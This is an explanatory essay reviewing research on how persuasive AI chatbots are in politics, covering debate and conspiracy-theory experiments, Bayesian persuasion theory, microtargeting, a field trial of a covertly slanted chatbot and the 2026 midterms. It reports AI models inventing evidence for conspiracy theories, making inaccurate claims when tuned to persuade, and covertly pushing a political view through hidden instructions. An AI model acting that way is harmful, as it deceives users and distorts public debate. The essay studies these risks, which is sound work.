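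For the same number of words, the AI was no more convincing than a well-prepared debater. It persuaded people more because it wrote more in the time available. The researchers think its advantage came from the number of factual claims it made, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 when they slowed it down. Participants also rated the slower AI lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, while their ratings of its warmth fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

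This explanation is probably right in outline, but it doesn't fully explain why the slowed AI only tied with the coached debaters. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54 per cent, or 1.6 per conversation, which means they made between four and five. Either each of the AI's claims was less persuasive, or the debaters had other strengths that made up for making fewer. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. Long, instant replies might work partly by leaving people no time to think of objections. If so, we would expect the AI's effect to fade unusually fast, but it faded no faster than the humans' effect.

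AI may have less of an advantage when it has to speak, because one of those 294-word replies would take two minutes at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues tested persuasion by phone in a study published in *PNAS*. They recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025 to discuss spending on either national defence or aid to the poor, according to Dolan's *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (2026). The calls lasted only two to three minutes, according to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. The AI asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. On average, people moved towards the AI's side, more so on defence than on aid.

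*The Sound of Persuasion*, by Busby and colleagues, tested whether a male voice persuades better than a female one and found no overall difference. It reports a penalty for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but this result is exploratory and needs further testing. The study shows that AI persuasion can work over the phone. Because it was designed to compare voices, it provides little evidence on whether an AI call works better or worse than typing or a human caller.

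### Which models persuade best

In an earlier *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, some of the same researchers studied what makes one AI more persuasive than another (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three British experiments with 76,977 participants in total. The average shift was 9.4 points. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of one model's effect remained, so the larger losses in the 2026 follow-up probably built up over several months.

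Larger models were modestly more persuasive. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. In their most successful method, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. So a party or government could build a persuasive chatbot without the largest model or its developer's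 cooperation, but it would need many conversations in which someone has recorded whether people changed their minds. A company with a popular chatbot is better placed than anyone else to collect those.

Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values and supplying plenty of facts. Supplying facts worked best, shifting views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some of the more psychological strategies did worse than the simple instruction.

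That last result has not held up for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same fact-heavy instruction to seven models from four companies, in two American experiments with 19,145 people. Compared with a plain instruction, it made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok slightly more persuasive but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations in which the AI urged people to take some action, such as signing a petition, were more persuasive than others, but those in which it cited more sources and numbers were not.

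These findings weaken the idea that facts explain AI persuasion, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that volume explains it. Under either instruction, the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation, compared with the participant's 68. Chen and colleagues also rated how prominent the evidence was instead of counting claims, and an AI may well suggest a petition because the person already seems to be changing their mind. I would give more weight to the experiment that slowed the AI down, because the researchers in that experiment changed the volume themselves.

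Chen and colleagues also compared AI with real campaign advertising. A video advert of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 13.5 percentage points. The AI conversations raised it by 20.3 points on average. These figures are changes in the share of people who support the policy, not in average agreement, so they aren't comparable with Hackenburg's. The advert also took a minute at most, while the chat ran to about seven exchanges. A campaign might reasonably prefer the advert if it can show it to many more people than will talk to its chatbot.

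Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments and Grok models the least. All the models did better when arguing for the liberal side. People in the second experiment always heard the case against their own view, so the liberal arguments went to conservatives. The models may argue the liberal side better, or the conservatives who sign up for online surveys may be easier to persuade.

### Choosing between candidates

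Views of a presidential candidate are harder to change than views of a policy, because people usually know more about the candidate and have more invested in the choice. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change views of candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

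Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, reports a small shift in the United States of nearly 4 points, about a third of which remained some weeks later. Candidate ratings moved by about 10 points in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. A smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics produced shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points. This fits Argyle's (2025) observation, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, that people's views on candidates are harder to change than their views on issues.

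Four points is still a lot for an election campaign. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that political adverts typically shift votes by less than one point. But a voter can think four points better of a candidate without changing their vote. The AI moved a candidate's opponents more than it moved supporters, and many of those opponents would have had to move much further before voting differently.

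Facts seem to have mattered here as well. When the researchers stopped the AI from using facts and evidence, its effect fell by more than half. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban might make a model worse at arguing in general. If so, the drop would not show that the facts themselves had persuaded people.

### Truth and falsehood

Even if AI persuades by supplying facts, the evidence gives little reason to hope that it is better at spreading true beliefs than false ones.

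In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that the models made. About 81 per cent were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use plenty of facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would shift views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

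The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a conversation probably makes false ones because it runs out of good ones. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants felt that the persuader had lied to them.

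In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, agreed to promote the theories just as readily and was about as effective. Participants rated the AI promoting the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one arguing against it, perhaps because it was telling them that their suspicions were justified.

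These figures compare participants' beliefs before and after the conversation, because the study had no control group that skipped the persuasion. This is a minor weakness, since earlier experiments with the same method found that people who chatted about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. It matters more that the participants chose theories they were already unsure about, which probably made them much easier to persuade than firm believers or firm sceptics.

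Truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a theory was more likely to cause a large change in belief. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case in favour. People who came to believe a theory were also not much more willing to post about it on social media, whereas those who heard it debunked became much less willing to spread it. When a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. However, that correction came immediately, from researchers who admitted that the first AI had misled people, and a propagandist would not provide one.

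Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments made the largest difference. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed. In about 15 per cent of conversations it failed to promote the theory, and often argued against it instead. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context, and the ministry with the one-sided pension chatbot could do the same.

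Developers can build this restraint into a model. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly went along with it, and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and lowered belief by 14 points. Participants were no better at resisting falsehood with one model than with another, so the outcome depended on the model. A government that wants to spread a falsehood can choose a model that will go along with it.

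### What the experiments leave out

Above all, the researchers paid people to take part. Outside a study, most people would have to choose to spend a quarter of an hour discussing a topic like housing policy with a chatbot. If only one voter in fifty did so, a 13-point effect on those voters would move average opinion in the whole country by about a quarter of a point, and most of that shift would be gone within a year. For reasons like this, Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into real influence.

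Payment does not fully explain why people take part in these conversations, though. Participants in the *Science* study had earned their fee after two exchanges and could have stopped, but they carried on for an average of seven. Many people apparently find talking to these systems about politics interesting enough to continue once they have started.

The experiments also presented only one side. In an election, someone who has just heard an AI's case for a candidate will soon encounter the other campaign, a sceptical friend or a newspaper. This may partly explain why most of the effect disappeared within months, although people also forget. All of these studies took place in democracies, where the other side is easy to find. The effects might last longer where a ruler has silenced the other side, but nobody has measured this.

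Other omissions could make the experiments understate what AI can do. Most participants had one short conversation on a given subject, with an unfamiliar AI they had no reason to trust. Someone who asks the same assistant for help every day might encounter its slant on an issue dozens of times without choosing to discuss politics. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade but frequent users were harder to persuade, so the effect of long familiarity is hard to predict. Participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which a political operator could choose not to disclose.

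## What does tailoring a message to each person add?

Researchers use "personalisation" for three practices. A campaign can choose messages by group, such as sending pensioners a leaflet about pensions. It can use stored personal data, for instance by giving a language model someone's age, party and past opinions before they start talking. The persuader can also adapt to replies during the conversation, as a canvasser does on a doorstep. Experiments suggest that stored personal data makes AI only slightly more persuasive. They provide much less evidence about choosing messages by group, though theory suggests this could matter a great deal.

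### Persuading rational listeners

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the listener is fully rational and knows what the speaker wants. In the paper's example, a judge initially thinks a defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report every finding honestly but can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to question. With the best choice, the prosecutor gets a conviction 60 per cent of the time, although the judge knows that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

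The same reasoning applies to a ruler. Suppose citizens think there is a 30 per cent chance that their ruler is competent. Half of them are lenient and will support him if they come to think the chance is at least 50 per cent. The other half are strict and need 75 per cent. If citizens learn nothing more, nobody supports him. If an audit office always published the truth about his competence, everyone would support him 30 per cent of the time.

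The ruler can do better by setting a rule for the audit office. It always gives a competent ruler a good report, and gives an incompetent one a good report with probability *q*. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the belief of a citizen who sees a good report:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

This equals 75 per cent when *q* is 1/7. In 100 such cases there would be 40 good reports, 30 of them deserved, and everyone would support the ruler in those 40 cases. Raising *q* to 3/7 would produce 60 good reports, but only half would be deserved, so the strict citizens would stop believing them and average support would fall to 30 per cent. The best public report therefore produces average support of 40 per cent.

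With private reports, the ruler can use the looser rule for lenient citizens and the tighter one for strict citizens. He wins the lenient half 60 per cent of the time and the strict half 40 per cent, an average of 50 per cent.

| What citizens receive | Lenient half (% support) | Strict half (% support) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole truth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
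| The best public report | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Separate private reports | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| A report the ruler can fake for free | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tailoring adds 10 points because the ruler no longer has to hold back with lenient citizens to stay believable to strict ones. Lenient citizens' average belief in his competence is still 30 per cent, because in 60 cases out of 100 they think he is 50 per cent likely to be competent, and in the other 40 they know he is incompetent. He gains by raising their belief just enough to win their support in as many cases as possible.

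### What the theory assumes

The example assumes that citizens know the audit office's rule, the ruler follows it, and nobody compares reports. It also assumes that each citizen decides independently. Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that their method does not extend easily to private messages when listeners care what others do, as people do when deciding whether to join a protest.

If the ruler can turn a bad report into a good one whenever he likes, he always will. Citizens who know this learn nothing from a good report, so they still think him 30 per cent likely to be competent and nobody supports him. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows more generally that when a speaker can send any message without penalty and wants the same thing whatever the truth is, every message he uses must benefit him equally, because otherwise he would always send the better one.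 *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022) shows that when tampering is only sometimes possible, a small increase in its likelihood can cause a sudden drop in what the speaker gains.

Rulers can limit their own control over the news to some extent. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Gitmez and Sonin, 2023) points out that dictators pass censorship laws and appoint editors whose leanings people know, rather than editing the news in real time. A chatbot's operator is much less constrained, because they can rewrite its hidden instructions in minutes. A fully rational user would therefore heavily discount the chatbot's political answers. Real users often know nothing about the instructions, so they may trust the chatbot more than a fully rational user would.

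A speaker who can't make a credible promise can still use facts that listeners can check. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) proves that, under general conditions, choosing which verifiable findings to disclose works as well as a binding rule. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) applies a similar idea to a challenger who needs votes from both left and right. Policies run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the status quo is 0. Left voters' ideal policy is −0.2 and right voters' is 0.4. The challenger truthfully tells the left that his policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2, and the right that it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Each range is just attractive enough to win that group over. If all policies are initially equally likely, he wins 30 per cent of the time. He never wins with a public message, because any message that attracts one group puts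 off the other.

The challenger in Titova's example tells no lies, but he wins elections he would lose if all voters had the same information. His strategy fails if nobody can check his statements or if every advert is public, so Titova recommends publishing all adverts.

The ruler example has the same weakness. If a lenient citizen with a good report learns that a strict neighbour received a bad one, he knows that the ruler is incompetent, because a competent ruler gets good reports everywhere. If everyone compares reports, the private reports amount to a public one, and average support can't exceed 40 per cent. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives an example of how fragile such schemes can be. A seller with a bad product sends private recommendations to three buyers. If the most sceptical buyer shares his message, the seller's expected profit falls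 from about 0.9 times the price of one item to about 0.002 times that price.

The seller can defend against leaks by randomly sending some discouraging messages even when the product is good, so that one leaked message no longer proves that the product is bad. The seller then keeps about a quarter of the original profit.

To tailor propaganda, a dictator also has to know what each citizen thinks. Gitmez and Sonin find that targeted propaganda works better than public propaganda only if the ruler knows people's attitudes and people have no other sources of information. But sceptics in a dictatorship have good reason to hide their views. If the ruler instead offers several news sources and lets people choose, he does no better than with one public message. In 1956, the Soviet leadership used party rank as a rough guide to loyalty. Local party secretaries received Nikita Khrushchev's speech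 denouncing Stalin in writing, ordinary members heard it read aloud at special meetings, and the leadership kept it secret from everyone else. A ruler could learn far more about people's views from an AI assistant they confide in, at least until they suspected that he was listening.

### What personal data adds in experiments

The largest test, in the 2025 *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, tried three ways of using personal data. The researchers gave the AI each participant's initial rating of the issue and a written explanation of it. They also trained models on conversations paired with this information and nine demographic and political details, such as age and party. Finally, they used the information to help a second model choose the most persuasive reply. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2, which is roughly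 a fifth of the gain from instructing the models to use plenty of facts.

People often cite a much larger figure from a debate experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 participants to short debates against a human or GPT-4, on topics that varied in how strongly people felt about them. Some opponents received personal data such as the participant's age and education. When GPT-4 with personal data and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. This is equivalent to 81.2 per cent higher odds of greater agreement after the debate, compared with a human opponent.

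Both figures compare AI with people, so they don't show what the personal data added. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The original article also reported a statistically significant difference between these two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* (2026) that it came from a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7 per cent increase in the odds, with a range of uncertainty from a 2.9 per cent decrease to a 127.6 per cent increase, so the data may have helped a lot, a little or not at all.

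*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction, repeats the misreading. It gives 81.2 per cent as the gain from personal data and wrongly says there is a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people in total for *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. Messages that ChatGPT tailored to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones. But *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* describes earlier research in which tailoring written political messages to demographic details gave little advantage. The paper suggested that personal data might help more in conversation, though the small gain in the *Science* study gives little support to that idea.

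Research from before chatbots also gives reason to doubt that tailoring adds much. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) cites 59 randomised experiments on political advertising that found small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the receiver. Targeting helps only if some people respond much more than others to a given message.

More recent research has not settled the question. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), AI outperformed humans in donation appeals across levels of personalisation, which suggests its advantage did not depend on personal data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) examines a more intrusive method, in which a language model adapts to people's physiological signals without telling them. This hidden adaptation would be a clear candidate for manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, even if it persuaded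 nobody.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement about whether tailoring helps comes from what researchers compare. A personalised AI may beat a human because it writes more, and a tailored message may beat a weak generic one that could have been improved without personal data. *Sensed but Not Told* notes that the large studies finding little benefit compared microtargeting with strong generic prompts. This comparison is more useful because a campaign that can afford personal data can also afford a good generic message.

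Salvi and colleagues split 900 people among 12 conditions, leaving about 75 in each, far too few to detect an improvement of half a point. Small studies can detect only large differences, so those that find a benefit tend to overestimate it. The *Science* study was far larger, so it deserves much more weight on this question.

Even there, the AI without stored data could read each person's objections and answer them. The 0.43 points are therefore the effect of adding a profile to a conversation that already adapts to replies. Nobody has cleanly measured how much the adapting itself adds. The same study found that conversations persuaded more than written messages, but the conversations also contained more material. Researchers could separate the effect of adapting from the effect of extra material by comparing an AI that responds to what people say with one that delivers equally long replies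 prepared in advance.

Researchers also measure different outcomes. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their donations. A study that measures whether a message felt convincing can therefore find a benefit that does not appear in a study of behaviour.

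None of these experiments tests the theory of private messages. In the theory, a ruler gains support without changing average belief, while the *Science* study measures a change in average agreement. More importantly, the researchers told the AI which issue to discuss and which side to take. A real campaign can choose a different issue for each voter, and may not need to change anyone's mind if it finds something they already agree with. The small effect of personal data in experiments is good evidence against the fear that an AI could use a profile to talk anyone into anything, but we can learn little from it about selective promises.

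### When there is no common text

Selective promises can cause political harm even if they persuade no better than a general manifesto. *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical politician who tells Alice, who dislikes immigrants, that he will curb immigration. He tells Bob, who is more progressive, that he will fight discrimination against immigrants at work. He tells unemployed people that he will raise monthly welfare payments, and people worried about tax that he will limit welfare to one year. He could keep all four promises, so he has not technically lied. But each voter gets a different picture of his party, and few would recognise his whole programme.

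A winner elected this way can claim almost any mandate, or none. Journalists and opponents also have trouble contesting what he said. A televised speech or a printed manifesto gives everyone the same words to check and argue about, but targeted online adverts can be "dark posts", which only the selected audience sees, so an opponent may not know there is an advert to answer. Donald Trump's 2016 campaign reportedly used dark posts to remind African-American voters of Hillary Clinton's old "super predators" remark, hoping to discourage them from voting.

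Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues caution against exaggerating these dangers, partly because people who see targeted adverts still get general political news elsewhere. This is reassuring in a country with a free press, but much less so where the ruler also controls the news.

Chatbots make the problem harder because they write a new answer for each user. A dark post is a fixed text that someone can save and publish, and thousands of people may have seen the same one. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, which is about medical information, observes that these systems merge their sources into a single account, fit it to the user and suggest what to do next. What they leave out is harder to inspect than the order of search results. Titova's remedy is also hard to apply to chatbots, because publishing every political conversation would expose citizens as well as the campaign.

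Users can still share screenshots, but two conflicting answers from a chatbot are weaker evidence of deliberate tailoring than two conflicting leaflets. Language models often word the same answer differently, and sometimes contradict themselves, without anyone intending it. This variation helps a dishonest operator avoid detection, as the random messages do in Haghtalab and colleagues' example. A reporter would need many answers to the same question, from users with different profiles, to show that the chatbot was systematically giving different groups different answers.

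## Does AI persuasion change politics outside experiments?

Nobody has shown that AI persuasion decided an election. In the best field experiment so far, a quietly slanted chatbot barely changed its users' views over eight weeks. People seldom discuss politics with a chatbot, and campaigns find it hard to start such conversations. But nearly all the field evidence comes from democracies, where voters can hear rival campaigns and choose between rival chatbots. Even there, a small effect could decide a close vote.

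### An assistant with a hidden aim

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. That was too blatant to miss, but a company could slant its chatbot more subtly. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this kind of subtle slant in a field experiment in the summer of 2026, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

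They built their own chatbot service and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Those who joined used the service for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It could raise the subject only where it fitted, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two.
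- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- The other 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. The table shows how far people moved towards the side the AI argued for. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals, roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

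| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no item | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The hidden arguments may have had no effect, since the first interval reaches zero. Velez and colleagues call the result statistically significant because they had registered a one-sided test, which checks only for movement towards the AI's side. They detected no effect in any of their seven weekly surveys. The experiment is more useful for putting an upper limit on the effect, because even the top of the interval is less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

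The yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month gives a much less precise estimate. The experiment can't rule out a shift of 3.7 points, which any campaign would welcome.

The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it when they found the hidden effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the 21 points lasted.

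### Why eight weeks did less than one conversation

People in the hidden-argument group had about 65 conversations each, and on average the chatbot argued its assigned side in only 1.2 of them. Only 44 per cent of the group had even one such conversation, and 40 per cent never saw basic income mentioned.

The researchers chose basic income because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. Only 0.3 per cent of conversations on the service concerned immigration, and 0.04 per cent concerned abortion. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which almost doubled that share.

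Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received the argument moved by 0.068 standard deviations, twice the group's average but less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also shorter: the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

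Fading probably contributed too. Among people who had a suitable conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. This is suggestive at best, because the researchers chose that group afterwards and its members may have differed from other users.

A hidden slant can work when people are already discussing the subject, so secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had secretly been told to argue that it is good for mental health. This moved participants' views by 0.17 standard deviations compared with people whose chatbot gave a balanced account, about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine. An operator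 who wanted to change opinion would do better to slant the answers to political questions that users already ask than to bring politics into conversations about something else.

Users in the hidden-argument group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They did not send detectably fewer messages, but the researchers were paying them to use the service.

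Velez and colleagues argue that a company that slanted its chatbot's answers could lose customers. That risk is a real deterrent when users can easily switch to another chatbot, but a weaker one when they can't, or when they feel vaguely dissatisfied without realising why.

### Reach multiplied by effect

A persuasion campaign's effect on the overall vote is the share of voters it reaches multiplied by its average effect on them.

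Suppose a campaign gets 2 per cent of voters to complete an open conversation that shifts support among them by 21 points. The overall vote moves by 0.02 × 21, or 0.42 points. If half of all voters instead use a slanted assistant that shifts support among them by 1 point, the vote moves by 0.5 × 1, or 0.5 points. The 1-point shift is an average across all the assistant's users, including those who never encounter the argument.

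A weak influence on many people can matter as much as a strong influence on a few. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people a message reaches usually matters more than how persuasive it is. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

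Either shift could decide a close vote. A ballot measure heading for 49.7 per cent of the vote would pass with an extra 0.42 points. In an election with five million voters, that is 21,000 people switching from no to yes, which changes the gap between the two sides by 42,000 votes. But a measure heading for 40 per cent would still lose by about 19 points, so a party can't use effects of this size to win over a country that is firmly against it.

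Both calculations are rough. Using the confidence intervals instead of the central estimates, the shift in the vote is 0.34 to 0.50 points for the open conversations and −0.8 to 1.85 points for the slanted assistant. The estimate for open conversations is probably too high for a real election. It takes an effect measured within minutes, on a policy few Americans have firm views about, and applies it to everyone the campaign reaches. The voters most willing to discuss politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most engaged, and engaged voters are usually the hardest to persuade.

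### AI in the 2026 midterms

Americans consulted chatbots about the November 2026 midterm elections, but mostly near the end of the campaign. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in September. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting. Users asked for advice on how to vote in only about 25 conversations, or 0.01 per cent.

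On Election Day, the share about elections or voting was ten times higher, at more than 5 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests and hear little about them from anyone else, so a slanted assistant could probably sway votes most easily there. The basic income experiment ended about five weeks before Election Day, so it missed the period when people asked most.

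Chatbots were still a minor source of political information in May 2026. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a survey that month of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters. Only 15 per cent expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68 per cent for news articles and 62 per cent for conversations with friends, family or colleagues.

Some campaigns used AI to text voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, a company that sells this service, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about fifty in the first half of 2026.

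Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of the people it contacts reply, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. So between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the people it contacts have a long exchange. The calculation above uses the top of that range, which comes from a company with a product to sell. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied. If a fifth of those who replied had a long exchange that moved them by the full 21 points, the vote among all the targeted voters would shift by 0.07 points.

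All these figures count messages and replies, not people who changed their minds. Researchers have measured the effect of ordinary campaign texts by comparing people who received them with people who didn't. Such texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. To learn whether AI texting does better, a campaign would need to make the same comparison by leaving out some voters at random.

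Besides trying to persuade voters, these bots record what each one cares about, and campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but used the bots so that more voters would feel heard. Recording voters' concerns may turn out to be more valuable than persuading them, because a campaign can use the answers to decide which promises to make to whom.

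### Covert operations by states

Foreign governments have used chatbots to write propaganda, but there is little sign that many people read it. OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, described five covert operations that had used its models, most run from Russia, China or Iran. The company rated each on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts and the community where it starts. As Tadepalli points out, none scored above 2. Many operations got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

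Because the scale measures spread and not persuasion, a low score is good evidence that an operation failed to find an audience, but a high score would not show that the audience believed anything. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught. A more skilful group might have escaped notice, or used a freely available model that no company monitors.

Accounts of domestic politics also often confuse AI's output with its effect. Before the 2024 presidential primary in New Hampshire, up to 20,000 voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. That figure doesn't measure how many people stayed home as a result. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, studied that year's elections in the United Kingdom, France and the European Union and found no significant evidence that AI had altered the results, according to Tech Policy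 Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

### The sceptical case

The sceptics accept that AI can persuade people in conversation, but they doubt that it can get enough people to talk to it. Simon thinks persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

Simon and Altay (2025) add in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that a lack of supply never limited propaganda. Anyone could already invent a story or post a photograph out of context, and most such material goes unnoticed. People look for claims that suit their existing views, and they get their political news from a few sources they trust. For most people, chatbots were not yet among those sources. In a 2024 survey they cite, 27 per cent of people trusted generative AI for political news and 7 per cent used it for this.

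Their best evidence comes from large field experiments on advertising. In one, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. In another, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. A 30-second advert is a much weaker form of persuasion than a long conversation, but these experiments show how little a campaign may gain even when it reaches people repeatedly.

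AI might still be cheaper. Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, a campaign with $10 million could persuade 133,000 to 208,000 voters using AI, or 100,000 using traditional methods. That saving is worthwhile but doesn't give campaigns a new kind of power, and Chen and colleagues also found that traditional methods were much easier to scale up.

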